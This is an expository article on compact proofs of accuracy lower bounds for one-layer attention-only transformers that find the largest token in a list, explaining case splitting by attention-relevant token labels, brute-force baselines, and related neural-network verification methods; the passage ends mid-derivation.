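# Splitting cases by attention pattern in proofs about small transformers

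## The model, the task and what counts as a proof

Splitting cases by attention pattern is a way to prove a lower bound on a small transformer's accuracy without running it on every possible input. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens. These are pieces of text in a language model and can be whole numbers in a simpler experiment. The transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each token counts towards the output. When one token receives nearly all of the attention, the others can change the output only slightly, so a single calculation can cover many sequences.

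In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method on transformers that pick out the largest number in a short list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it carries out, and they wanted to know whether such an explanation could shorten a formal proof. They deliberately kept the task simple. Formal verification takes so much work that engineers have verified very few large programs, and none comparable to a large transformer, so it was an open question whether anyone could reason about a model's behaviour with less work than trying every input.

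### The task and the network

An input is a sequence of k tokens, each a whole number from 0 to N − 1, where N is the vocabulary size. Tokens may repeat. The correct answer is the largest token, m. The last token is called the query token, q, because the network produces its answer at the last position. In the sequence 12, 31, 20, 30, m = 31 and q = 30. In some sequences, q and m are equal.

The network has one layer, which consists of a single attention head, the unit that moves information between positions. GPT-3, for comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with blocks called multilayer perceptrons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) removed the perceptrons to make models simple enough to reverse-engineer. Gross and colleagues adopted the one-layer version with a single head, and also left out bias terms and layer normalisation,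 a rescaling step that most transformers include.

The calculation starts by replacing each token with a vector of d numbers from a learned table, where d is the model width. The network adds to it a second learned vector that depends only on the position. The head then compares the vector at the last position with the vector at every position, the last one included, and gives each position a number, the attention score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum of all k such results. The weights are therefore positive and sum to 1, and a score that is higher by 1 means a weight about 2.72 times as large. (Language models of this family also have a mask that stops each position from attending to later ones. The last position has none after it, so the mask makes no difference to the answer.)

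Each position contributes a list of N numbers, one for each possible answer. The head outputs the average of these k lists, weighted by the attention on each position. The vector at the last position also bypasses the head and contributes another N numbers, called the direct term, which depend only on the query token. Adding the direct term to the head's output gives the logits, and the network's answer is the token with the highest logit.

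In symbols, let E_t be the vector for token t and P_i the vector for position i. Let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be the head's four d × d matrices, and W_U the d × N matrix that converts a vector into logits. If t is the token at position i and A_i is the attention weight there, then

score at position i = (E_q + P_k) W_Q W_Kᵀ (E_t + P_i)ᵀ / √d

logits = Σ_i A_i (E_t + P_i) W_V W_O W_U + (E_q + P_k) W_U

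The first line determines where the head attends, and the second determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two operations are separable, and the proofs rely heavily on this. The other tokens in the sequence affect how much weight a token gets, through the sum in the softmax, but not what it contributes. A program can therefore tabulate every token's contribution once, before it considers any sequence.

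### Scores and values

The same token has a slightly different vector at each position in the sequence. Gross and colleagues therefore split each position vector into the average over all k positions and a deviation from that average. They add the average to the token's vector and keep the deviation separate. The attention score at position i is then the sum a_t + b_i of a token score a_t and a position score b_i. Both scores come from a comparison with the last position, so they depend on the query token q.

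The contributions split the same way, though here a further simplification helps. A proof that the network answers correctly does not need the logits themselves, only their order. So fix one wrong answer y and take the logit difference, the logit for y minus the logit for m. The network is right when this difference is negative for every one of the N − 1 wrong answers. Define the token value v_t as the amount that token t would add to the logit difference if it had all the attention weight, leaving its position aside, and the position value w_i as the corresponding amount for the deviation at position i. The attention weights and the logit difference are then

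A_i = exp(a_t + b_i) / Σ_j exp(a_s + b_j)

logit difference = Σ_i A_i (v_t + w_i) + direct term

where t is the token at position i and s the token at position j. The direct term is likewise a difference now: its entry for y minus its entry for m. High values are bad for the network and negative ones are good.

| Symbol | Name | What it measures | What it depends on besides t or i |
|---|---|---|---|
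| a_t | Token score | Part of the attention score due to token t | The query token q |
| b_i | Position score | Part of the attention score due to position i | The query token q |
| v_t | Token value | Push of token t towards the wrong answer | The wrong answer y and the largest token m |
| w_i | Position value | Push of position i towards the wrong answer | The wrong answer y and the largest token m |

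A token's value depends on the wrong answer y. Suppose the head copies whatever it attends to in the sequence 12, 31, 20, 30, where the right answer is 31. Against y = 30, the token 30 has a large positive value, because copying it raises the logit for 30 and not the logit for 31. Against y = 12, the token 30 has little effect on the difference between the logits for 12 and 31, and the harmful token is 12. Each pair of right and wrong answers therefore has its own table of harmful tokens, and a proof has to cover every wrong answer.

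### What the trained models do

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, with N = 64, k = 4 and d = 32. Each network has 8,320 weights, counting the entries of all its tables and matrices. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, and took under an hour on one processor. The networks reached a mean accuracy of 0.9992 over all possible inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between networks. That mean corresponds to about 13,000 wrong answers among nearly 17 million sequences.

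All 151 models work in much the same way. The head gives larger tokens higher scores and copies what it attends to. The score a_t rises by 1.236 on average from one token to the next, so the attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4. The scores barely depend on the query token q, although the formula allows each q its own set of scores. To check this, Gross and colleagues decomposed the 64 × 64 table of token scores into components, each the product of a function of q and a function of t. The leading component was about 620 times as large as the next. Its q part was almost constant, and its t part rose steadily with token size.

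Position also matters little. The position scores averaged about 0.31 in magnitude, a quarter of the change in score from a one-step increase in token size. When Gross and colleagues set them all to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The copying table lists how much each attended token adds to each logit. On average, a token adds 21.7 more to its own logit than to another token's. In a typical network, though, the smallest tokens, up to about 6, add more to some other logit than to their own. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because it can decide the answer only when the largest token in the sequence is that small. Only 2,401 of the possible sequences, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of tokens from 0 to 6. The entries of the direct term average around 2.5 in size, which is small compared with the copying.

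By these averages, in the sequence 12, 31, 20, 30, the token 31 receives about 3.4 times the weight of 30, which is one step below it. That gives 31 about 77% of the weight and 30 about 23%, and almost none goes to 20 and 12. Against the wrong answer 30, the token 31 contributes about 0.77 × (−21.7) and the token 30 about 0.23 × 21.7. The sum is close to −12, and a direct term of typical size would not reverse it. If the query token were 29 instead, two steps below the largest, 31 would receive about 92% of the weight and the margin would be wider.

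This explains why the networks tend to be right, but it falls well short of a guarantee. The 21.7 is an average over the wrong answers, and a single wrong answer with a high enough logit makes the network fail. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the strongest competitor typically trailed the right answer by at least 7 when the head put all its weight on the largest token. A proof has to use the actual entries of the tables, including the unfavorable ones.

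### The two parts of a proof

A proof in this setting gives a lower bound on the accuracy of one trained network. Accuracy is the share of all N^k sequences on which the network gives the right answer. The proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a particular program, given any weights for this architecture, returns a number no higher than the true accuracy of the network with those weights. The second is a record of running the program on the trained network's weights. If the program returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs, and 0.95 is its certified accuracy.

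The theorem does not assume that the network performs well or that it attends to the largest token. A badly trained network gets a low bound. The same theorem therefore covers all 151 networks, and only the program has to be run separately for each one. Interpretability helps in designing the program. A correct account of how the network works suggests which shortcuts will loosen the bound only slightly, while a mistaken account leads to a weak bound but never a false one.

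In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) interviewed Jason Gross about how this looks in practice. The program is a function in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and the theorem is a pen-and-paper argument, although Gross said that both could go into a proof assistant, software that checks each logical step. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge accounts of what networks do, describes the arrangement as a verifier, a program that takes the weights and a separate explanation as inputs and returns a worst-case bound. In the work on largest numbers, the explanation is instead built into the choice of program.

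Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how much computation it takes to run the program that checks it. They ignore the length of the written theorem, because even the list of the network's weights is much longer than any reasonable argument of this kind. They measure the computation in two ways, by how it grows with N, k and d and by a count of arithmetic operations on the actual networks. The time someone spends finding the proof does not count, since what matters is how quickly someone else can check it. A proof is still short if its program finishes in a second but took months of studying the network to write.

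Proof length is a sensible measure only if checking time grows in proportion to it. Gross and colleagues accept any formal system with that property, such as ordinary set theory. In some systems based on type theory, a short proof can take a lot of computation to check, so for those they would count the checking steps instead.

People still have to devise the theorem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up on which Gross is a corresponding author, identifies the main obstacle to proofs about larger models as the need to write one by hand for each model and task. It outlines a way to automate this, but the method does not yet give useful bounds for a whole network.

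The theorem concerns real numbers, but computers round. A complete proof would also need to bound the rounding error in the program's result and how far rounding changes the network's own accuracy. Gross and colleagues leave both bounds for later and expect existing techniques to supply them. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, makes the same reservation about proofs for circuits, the parts of a transformer that carry out one task. Those proofs hold for the circuit in exact arithmetic, but not bit for bit for the program that runs on the computer. The omission is probably minor for networks whose margins are several units wide.

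### Brute force

The simplest program that fits the definition runs the network on every sequence, compares each answer with the largest token, and divides the number of right answers by N^k. Its theorem takes one line to prove, because the program returns the accuracy itself, which is trivially a lower bound on the accuracy. No other proof can give a better bound, and this one requires no understanding of the network. It also largely avoids the rounding problem, because it uses the network's own computations, rounding included.

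Stopping early takes less computation but gives a weaker proof, because every sequence that the program skips has to count as wrong. Running half of the inputs can certify at most 50% accuracy, and running none certifies only that accuracy is at least zero. If someone picks out in advance the sequences the network gets right, and the program runs those first, the certified accuracy grows in proportion to the number of inputs run, up to the network's true accuracy. Certifying 90% in this way for k = 4 takes about 15.1 million runs. This linear relationship is the baseline for any proof that groups inputs together.

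With N = 64 and k = 4 there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences, and Gross told Filan that the full run takes a minute or a minute and a half. But each additional token multiplies the number of sequences by 64. At k = 5 there are more than a billion, and Gross and colleagues chose k = 4 for their main experiments because it was the longest sequence length for which the brute-force proof was feasible. At k = 20 there are 64^20 = 2^120 sequences, or about 1.3 × 10^36. Even if each took no longer to check than a sequence of four tokens, the run would last more than 10^23 years. Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took.

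The size of the network has little to do with how much computation brute force takes. Somani also worked with a transformer of around 8,000 parameters, on two tasks in which it picks the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches an opening one. Each task had 128 possible inputs, so checking them all was enough to show that the circuit always made the right choice. Somani needed more elaborate methods only for other properties, such as whether the choice survives small disturbances inside the network. Two networks of nearly the same size can thus differ by a factor of more than 100,000 in the computation brute force takes, purely because of how many inputs they handle.

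Testing a random sample of inputs would take much less computation, and Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy this way for sequences longer than four. Sampling is often good enough for an overall average, but it can easily miss a small set of sequences on which the network always fails, and it gives no certainty about any input outside the sample.

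## What it means to split cases by attention

A proof shorter than brute force has to settle many sequences with one calculation. The natural way is to sort the sequences into groups, called cases, run one check per case, and add up the sizes of the cases that pass. If a case passes, the network gives the right answer on every sequence that the proof counts for that case.

### When a split is sound

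Suppose a program has a list of groups and, for each group G, a number n_G of inputs to count if the check on G succeeds. It then returns

certified accuracy = (sum of n_G over all groups whose check succeeds) / N^k

This is a valid lower bound if no input is counted in two groups and each check covers every input counted for its group. The sum then counts each input at most once and includes only inputs the network gets right, so it cannot exceed the number of right answers.

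Both conditions are easy to break. If one group held every sequence that contains a 31 and another held every sequence that contains a 30, the sequence 12, 31, 20, 30 would be counted twice, and the program could certify more than 100%. Coverage fails if the check only tries a few typical members of a group, because the network could still make a mistake on the others. A theorem has to prove that the calculation applies to every member of the group, whatever the network's weights are.

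To keep the proof short, the program must also be able to compute n_G without listing the group's members, since otherwise it would go through all N^k inputs. For some groups this takes one line of arithmetic. For example, (m + 1)^k sequences have no token above m, and m^k of these do not contain m, so (m + 1)^k − m^k sequences have m as their largest token. For m = 31 and k = 4, that is 125,055 sequences.

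An input that belongs to no group counts as an error, just as a skipped input does in brute force, so a proof can leave out difficult inputs in exchange for a known reduction in certified accuracy. In their shortest proofs, Gross and colleagues leave out all sequences in which another token comes too close to the largest one. If a group fails its check, every input in it also counts as an error, even though the network may answer most of them correctly. Certified accuracy can therefore be far below true accuracy even when the network makes few mistakes.

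A failed check matters more for a larger group, and group sizes vary enormously. With k = 4, the sequences that end in 63, the highest token, make up 1/64 of all inputs, or 262,144 sequences. Only one sequence has 0 as its largest token. The trained networks copy the smallest tokens badly, but a proof loses little even if it fails on nearly all the groups where such a token is the largest.

The inputs need not be equally likely. If they are not, the program uses each group's probability instead of its size, and it must also be able to compute this efficiently. Gross and colleagues point out that the bound may be weak if the distribution is far from the uniform one used in training, because the proof may then use too little computation on the groups that matter most. The checks do not change, so a group that has passed stays safe under any distribution, including one that an adversary chooses.

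A single calculation usually covers thousands of inputs by replacing whatever the proof does not track with the value that hurts the network's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case replacement "pessimizing" and compare it to a common interpretability test, in which researchers overwrite the parts of a network that their explanation leaves out and check whether the network still works. The test might fill in zeros or averages, but a proof has to fill in the worst possible values.

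The resulting combination need not correspond to any real input. Soundness requires only that each real input have a counterpart in the check on which the network does no better. For example, the position values w_i enter the logit difference as an attention-weighted average, which cannot exceed the largest w_i. A check can therefore use the largest w_i for the whole sequence, as if the head attended only to that position, while calculating the token part with attention spread out. No sequence behaves like this, but the network does at least as well on every real sequence.

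Gross and colleagues do most of this search for the worst case by hand. Their theorems narrow the candidates to a short list that holds for any weights, so the program only has to evaluate that list. An ordinary optimisation program would instead search step by step, separately for each network.

### Fixing the attention weights

The attention weights seem an obvious thing to group by, since they are the only part of this network that makes its output hard to analyse. If the weights A_i are fixed, the logit difference is a weighted sum of the tokens' contributions, so each position adds its own amount regardless of the others. A program could then find the worst sequence by choosing the worst token for each position separately, checking kN values instead of N^k combinations. For k = 4, that is 256 instead of nearly 17 million.

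Grouping inputs by their exact attention weights produces about as many groups as there are inputs, most of them with a single member. If two sequences have the same query token and exactly the same list of weights, their scores must agree at every position, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, and the last position has the same score in both sequences. The sequences are therefore the same unless two tokens happen to have identical scores. Two sequences with different query tokens could have the same weights only by a similar coincidence.

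Rounding the weights would merge some of these groups. But the program would then have to count the sequences in each range, and that number depends on the trained scores. A group defined by tokens has the same size in every network, so one formula works for all 151 models.

Splitting by attention is slightly indirect in this work. The labels consist of tokens, chosen because they determine or limit the attention weights.

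### Why naming the attended token is not enough

A check is worthless if the only information it uses about the weights is that the head attends to the largest token. The head usually does this in the trained networks, and labeling cases by this fact alone would give only 64 cases.

Gross and colleagues start from the elementary fact that a weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers averaged. For token values v_i and weights A_i that are at least zero and sum to 1,

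max v − Σ_i A_i v_i = Σ_i A_i (max v − v_i) ≥ 0

since no term on the right is negative. The average reaches the maximum when all the weight falls on a token with the highest value. If a proof allows any weights at all, this is its worst case.

In 12, 31, 20, 30, with 30 as the wrong answer, the token 31 has a value of about −21.7 and the token 30 a value of about 21.7. The worst weights put all the attention on 30, so the head copies 30 instead of the largest token, and the check fails by a wide margin. The same happens for any sequence that contains a smaller token which the head copies correctly, because that token can be taken as the wrong answer and given all the weight. Only sequences that repeat a single token can pass, and there are 64 of those among nearly 17 million. Gross and colleagues describe the result as a useless bound of 0%.

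Even a label that guarantees that the position with the largest token gets the most weight is too weak. With four positions, the highest weight can be barely above 25%. If the other three positions all hold the token 30, they share nearly 75%, and the logit difference is about 0.75 × 21.7 − 0.25 × 21.7, or roughly 11 in favour of the wrong answer. With twenty positions, the highest weight can be barely above 5%. If the head copied perfectly and the direct term were zero, the largest token would need more than half of the total weight to guarantee it a higher logit than a single token repeated in all the other positions. So a useful label has to limit how much weight the other positions get.

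A fixed network can produce only a limited set of attention weightings, at most N^k, each computed from a definite set of scores. Gross and colleagues therefore look for a somewhat larger set that contains every weighting that can occur. Its worst members should still correspond to giving harmful tokens as much weight as possible, and a program should be able to find them quickly.

Some care is needed over which tokens are the harmful ones. Take m = 31 and q = 30, and let 12 be the wrong answer. The token 12 has the highest value, about 21.7, because copying it raises the logit for 12. But it lies 19 steps below 31 and gets almost no weight. In 12, 31, 12, 30 the token 31 keeps about 77% of the weight, and the logit difference is close to −17. In 30, 31, 30, 30 there is no 12 to copy, but the three 30s cut the weight on 31 to about 53%, and the difference shrinks to about −12. The token 30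 does more damage here than 12 does, purely by drawing attention away from 31. (Like the earlier estimates, these figures rest on the average step in score and the average copying advantage. They leave out the direct term and the small position effects.)

### Labels made of tokens

The least drastic grouping ignores only the order of the tokens before the last one. Each group's label consists of the query token and the multiset of the other k − 1 tokens (which tokens occur and how often). Since position affects the weights only slightly, the members of a group behave almost alike, and the check can assume the worst order. There are N choices of query token and C(N + k − 2, k − 1) multisets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 4 this gives 64 × 45,760 = 2,928,640 groups, less than a sixfold reduction. For k = 20 the reduction is a factor of about 10^16, which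 leaves around 1.3 × 10^20 groups. Checking them at the speed of the brute-force run on four tokens would take more than ten million years.

A shorter list of cases has to leave some tokens unspecified. It is natural to build each label around the pair (m, q), because m and q together determine which tables of scores and values apply against each wrong answer. Only the tokens in the remaining positions are then unknown. Since q cannot exceed m, there are N(N + 1)/2 = 2,080 such pairs, regardless of k.

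But the pair alone only loosely constrains the attention weights. With m = 31, q = 30 and k = 4, the weight on 31 ranges from about 91% in 31, 31, 31, 30 down to 53% in 30, 31, 30, 30. The range narrows if we also fix c, the number of positions before the last one that hold a token other than m. If c = 1, the weight on 31 is between 77% and 87%, and if c = 2, it is between 53% and 77%. The range also depends on how close the other tokens are to 31.

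The count matters more for longer sequences. If a network for k = 20 had the same average step in score, a single 31 among nineteen 30s would get about 15% of the weight. A sequence of nineteen 31s and one 30 has the same pair (31, 30), but its 31s would together get over 98%.

Naming the third token r as well removes what is left of the uncertainty, apart from the order. If q is smaller than m and the c other positions all hold r, then without the position scores

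weight on m = (k − 1 − c) exp(a_m) / [(k − 1 − c) exp(a_m) + c exp(a_r) + exp(a_q)]

This is about 77% for m = 31, q = 30, c = 2 and r = 20, and 53% for r = 30.

Unlike the other labels, (m, q, c, r) does not place every input in exactly one group. The sequence 12, 31, 20, 30, for example, has two different third tokens, 12 and 20, so no single r fits it. Gross and colleagues therefore use (m, q, c) to divide the inputs into groups that do not overlap, and within each group they run a separate check for every r. These checks cover only pure sequences, which contain no tokens other than m, q and r. A theorem then extends success on pure sequences to mixtures of the third tokens that passed. The number of (m, q, c, r) labels is therefore the number of checks, and the number of (m, q, c) labels is the number of groups.

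Of the 2,080 (m, q) pairs, 64 have q = m and the other 2,016 have q < m. If q < m, at least one earlier position must hold m, so c runs from 0 to k − 2. If q = m, c runs from 0 to k − 1, except when m = 0, where no smaller token exists and c can only be 0. For k = 4, this gives 2,016 × 3 + 63 × 4 + 1 = 6,301 (m, q, c) labels.

For (m, q, c, r), there is no r to choose when c = 0, which gives 2,080 labels. When c is at least 1, r can be any of the m tokens below m. If q is also below m, it has m possible values too, so summing m² over all values of m gives 85,344 combinations of m, q and r. If q = m, there are 2,016 combinations. For k = 4, c can take two positive values when q is below m and three when q = m, so the total is 2,080 + 2 × 85,344 + 3 × 2,016 = 178,816 labels.

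| Label | Number of labels in general | k = 4 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | N^k | 16,777,216 | 2^120, about 1.3 × 10^36 |
| Exact attention weights | At most N^k | About as many as sequences | About as many as sequences |
| Query token and multiset of the rest | N × C(N + k − 2, k − 1) | 2,928,640 | About 1.3 × 10^20 |
| (m, q, c, r) | N(N + 1)/2 + (k − 2)N(N − 1)(2N − 1)/6 + (k − 1)N(N − 1)/2 | 178,816 | 1,576,576 |
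| (m, q, c) | (k − 1)N(N − 1)/2 + k(N − 1) + 1 | 6,301 | 39,565 |
| (m, q) | N(N + 1)/2 | 2,080 | 2,080 |
| Most-attended token | N | 64 | 64 |

The number of cases drops mainly because the labels no longer record the third tokens in full. Between k = 4 and k = 20, the number of sequences grows by a factor of 2^96, while the number of (m, q, c, r) labels grows about ninefold. For large N and k, there are roughly kN³/3 (m, q, c, r) labels and kN²/2 (m, q, c) labels. These are counts of cases, not operations. Checking a large group may take more work than one run of the network, or may rely on a bound so loose that the check fails.

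The groups also meet the condition on sizes. A group (m, q, c) contains C(k − 1, c) × m^c sequences, because there are C(k − 1, c) ways to choose which c of the earlier positions hold something other than m, and each of those positions can hold any of the m smaller tokens. For m = 31 and q = 30 with k = 4, the sizes are 1, 93 and 2,883 for c = 0, 1 and 2. They add up to 2,977, which equals 32³ − 31³, the number of ways to fill three positions with tokens up to 31 so that at least one is 31. Summed over all m, q and c, the sizes add up to N^k, so the split leaves out no sequences.

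The example also shows the risk of a coarse label. Within the pair (31, 30), the sequence 30, 31, 30, 30 has an estimated logit difference of only −1.5 against the wrong answer 30, and a direct term of ordinary size could make the difference positive. A single check for the whole pair would then fail, and all 2,977 sequences would count as errors, including 12, 31, 20, 30, which has a margin of about 12. If the label included c, the 94 sequences with c = 0 or 1 would not count as errors as long as their own checks passed. Most of the group has c = 2, and only a finer label or a restriction on which third tokens to cover can help with those sequences.

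### Hard attention, ReLU splits and softmax bounds

If attention fell on only one token, most of these difficulties would disappear. Hard attention is a simplified form that gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) distinguishes two versions that treat ties differently. For the scores (3, 7, 4, 7), leftmost-hard attention gives the weights (0, 1, 0, 0), and average-hard attention gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5).

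Bollig also constructs a hard-attention head that computes a maximum. It uses each number as both its score and its value, so it returns the largest number. The trained networks learned much the same arrangement, but with softmax. With hard attention, the attended token would be enough to label a case, because every other token gets exactly zero weight. The 2,080 pairs (m, q) would then determine the output, apart from the small position values.

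A proof that splits cases by attention keeps the softmax weights and bounds how much weight can go to the wrong tokens. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a proof that replaced it with hard attention would be about a different network. Researchers have verified programs written for hard attention, but that work is separate from the study of trained softmax networks.

In mainstream verification, the most similar method is splitting on ReLUs. A ReLU is a common unit in neural networks that passes a positive input on unchanged (active) and turns a negative one into zero (inactive). An activation pattern specifies which of the network's ReLUs are active and which are inactive. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, a network with a fixed activation pattern reduces to a single affine map, a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to check. The attention network behaves in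 much the same way once its attention weights are fixed.

With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n patterns, so verifiers avoid checking them all. They use branch and bound, which builds a tree of cases by splitting one ReLU at a time into its two states. Before each split, the verifier computes bounds on the inputs to the remaining ReLUs. A ReLU whose input is certain to be positive or negative needs no split. The verifier also stops splitting a branch once the bounds settle it. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to choose which ReLU to split next.

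According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), current verifiers can also divide the set of inputs. They certify a property when every part passes, or refute it when one part yields a counterexample. *Closing the Loop* also notes that splitting a neuron does not automatically tighten the bounds, because standard bounding methods treat each neuron separately and do not pass the new information to the rest of the network. Newer verifiers add that information through extra terms in the calculation.

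A ReLU has two states, whereas attention weights can take almost as many values as there are inputs, so the cases have to be defined some other way. The network that Gross and colleagues study has no ReLUs to split anyway. Branch and bound usually decides whether a property holds throughout a region, so one counterexample ends the search. A proof of accuracy has to count the inputs in each case, but it can tolerate failures, since a failed case only lowers the total. Branch and bound also chooses its cases during the run, splitting again wherever the bounds are too loose, while Gross and colleagues fix theirs beforehand.

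Other verifiers bound attention without splitting. They typically start from one input, allow small changes to it, and try to prove that the answer stays the same across the whole region of changed inputs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) does this for models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. Its region consists of all small shifts in the vectors of selected words. Since attention scores are sums of products, the verifier has to bound a product xy from ranges for x and y alone. It replaces the curved surface xy with flat planes above and below it.

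Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Then xy is at most x and at most y. Each gives a valid bounding plane, but the first is loose where x is large and y is small, and the second is loose in the opposite corner. The leading earlier method always used a plane from the same side. Liu and colleagues combine the two sides and write the combination with a ReLU, so they can apply existing techniques for bounding ReLUs. Over 1,400 verification tasks on ten models, their method was more precise on most tasks but ran more slowly. If the bounds satisfy the property, so does the network, but a failure may be a false alarm, just as a check can fail on a group whose members are all answered correctly.

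*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a sharper bound for softmax itself. It considers a verifier that knows only a fixed value for each position and a lower and an upper limit for its score. The paper proves that the worst weighted average occurs when every score is at one of its two limits, which leaves 2^K combinations for K positions. If the verifier sorts the positions by value, the worst case always has the scores on one side of some cut-off at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, so only K + 1 candidates remain. No sound method that uses the same information can give a tighter bound.

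In tests on small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones using 16 tokens per image, splitting cases by attention pattern let the verifier certify 77.8% of correctly classified images at one level of disturbance, up from 20.3%. In synthetic tests at a lower level of disturbance, the certified share fell as inputs got longer, from 18% of cases with 4 positions to under 1% with 16 and none with 32 or more. The networks' real margins also shrank with length, so loose bounds only partly explain the drop.

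Improving on this bound requires information that the separate ranges leave out. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list correlations between scores, the connection between a token's score and its value, and a smaller set of scores that can occur. Splitting by tokens supplies this kind of information. Take m = 31, q = 30 and c = 2 again, with 12 as the wrong answer. A proof that uses only the ranges has to allow the two unspecified tokens to combine token 30's high score with token 12's high value, although no token has both, and the estimated logit difference is about −5. When each token keeps its own score and value, the worst case is the pair of 30s, at about −12.

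A proof can combine the two approaches by splitting into cases and then using ranges inside each one, but they usually serve different purposes. Gross and colleagues observe that most earlier verification work establishes local robustness, meaning that small changes around a given input do not alter the answer. A lower bound on accuracy concerns the entire set of inputs. A single region covering that set would let the scores at every position vary from those of token 0 to those of token 63, which is nearly the same as allowing any attention weights.

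## Why sequences with one repeated third token are the worst cases

Most sequences in an (m, q, c) group mix several third tokens, but the program checks only pure sequences, which repeat a single third token. To verify that the network is right on 12, 31, 20, 30, for example, it checks 12, 31, 12, 30 and 20, 31, 20, 30. If the network is right on both by a large enough margin, it must also be right on the mixed sequence. Gross and colleagues prove this for any network weights.

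The argument deals with the tokens first and then with their order. The position values w_i come last, because they would spoil both steps.

### Mixing two third tokens

Fix the query token q, the largest token m and one wrong answer y. Without the position values, the head contributes

s = Σ_i v_t exp(a_t + b_i) / Σ_i exp(a_t + b_i)

to the logit difference, where t is the token at position i. A high s is bad for the network. Because the token score and the position score add up, the exponential is a product of two factors. Write h_t = exp(a_t) for the token factor and p_i = exp(b_i) for the position factor. Then

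s = Σ_i v_t h_t p_i / Σ_i h_t p_i

A position is fixed if it is the last one or holds m, and free otherwise, so there are c free positions. Let S be the fixed positions' contribution to the numerator, and T their contribution to the denominator.

Suppose there are two free positions, i and j, which hold the tokens x and z. Compare this mixture with the two pure sequences that have x in both places or z in both places:

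s_xz = (S + v_x h_x p_i + v_z h_z p_j) / (T + h_x p_i + h_z p_j)

s_xx = (S + v_x h_x (p_i + p_j)) / (T + h_x (p_i + p_j))

s_zz = (S + v_z h_z (p_i + p_j)) / (T + h_z (p_i + p_j))

Let λ = p_i / (p_i + p_j), position i's share of the sum of the two position factors. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of s_xx by λ, and those of s_zz by 1 − λ, changes neither fraction. After this scaling, the two numerators add up to the numerator of s_xz, and the two denominators add up to its denominator.

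A fraction built in this way always lies between the two it comes from. A footballer's penalty record works the same way: goals and attempts both add up over two seasons, so the combined success rate lies between the rates for the separate seasons. In symbols, if D_xx and D_zz are the denominators of the pure sequences, then

s_xz = θ s_xx + (1 − θ) s_zz, where θ = λ D_xx / (λ D_xx + (1 − λ) D_zz)

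All the quantities in θ are positive, so θ lies between 0 and 1. At least one of the two pure sequences is therefore as bad for the network as the mixture, or worse.

The earlier estimates against the wrong answer 12 were about −17 for the sequence 12, 31, 12, 30 and about −12 for 30, 31, 30, 30. The estimate for the mixture 12, 31, 30, 30 is about −14.

Nothing in the argument depends on having only two free positions. Let F be the sum of the position factors p_i over all the free positions, and let s_r be the head's contribution when every free position holds r:

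s_r = (S + F v_r h_r) / (T + F h_r)

If each free position in any mixture is weighted by its share p_i / F, the mixture's numerator is the weighted average of the pure numerators, and its denominator is the same weighted average of the pure denominators. So s is a weighted average of the s_r of the third tokens in the sequence, and it cannot exceed the largest of them.

Gross and colleagues prove this one pair of tokens at a time. In Lemma 8, they subtract the fractions and show that s_xx − s_xz and s_zz − s_xz have opposite signs unless both are zero. So if a sequence has two different third tokens, one of the two replacements does at least as much damage. If both differences are zero, either replacement will do, because neither changes s. Repeating the step leads to a pure sequence. Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) use the same argument to go from two third tokens to three in *Compact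 Proofs*, a set of slides that includes the program's code. For k = 4 the induction can stop there, because a sequence has at most three third tokens, and has three only when q = m.

### Which third token is the worst

The worst third token is not necessarily the one with the highest value, as the example of tokens 12 and 30 showed. An exact comparison must account for both a token's value and the attention it receives.

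Suppose a sequence has two copies of m and two free positions, and we ignore position effects. For k = 4, this is the case q = m and c = 2. Token m has score 0 and value −10, x has score −1.2 and value 12, and z has score −3.6 and value 30. The token factors are then 1 for m, about 0.301 for x and about 0.027 for z.

| Tokens in the free positions | Weight on m | Weight on x | Weight on z | Contribution s |
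|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | 76.9% | 23.1% | none | −4.9 |
| x and z | 85.9% | 12.9% | 1.2% | −6.7 |
| z and z | 97.3% | none | 2.7% | −8.9 |

For this wrong answer, the value of z is two and a half times that of x, yet two copies of x bring the network much closer to a mistake than two copies of z do. The contribution of a mixture must lie between those of the two pure sequences, so replacing one x with z makes a mistake less likely.

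A rearrangement of the formula for s_r shows where the difference comes from. The fixed positions alone would give the contribution S/T, which is −10 here. Adding the third tokens changes this to

s_r = S/T + (total weight on r) × (v_r − S/T)

A token changes s by the attention it gets multiplied by the distance of its value from the baseline. The two copies of x get 23.1% of the weight, and the value of x lies 22 above the baseline, so they raise s by about 5.1. The value of z lies 40 above the baseline, but z gets 2.7% of the weight, so it raises s by only about 1.1.

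To compare two candidates x and z directly, subtract their pure contributions and multiply by both denominators, which are positive:

(S + F v_x h_x)(T + F h_z) − (S + F v_z h_z)(T + F h_x)

The product ST cancels, and every remaining term contains the positive number F. Dividing by F leaves

T (v_x h_x − v_z h_z) − S (h_x − h_z) + F h_x h_z (v_x − v_z)

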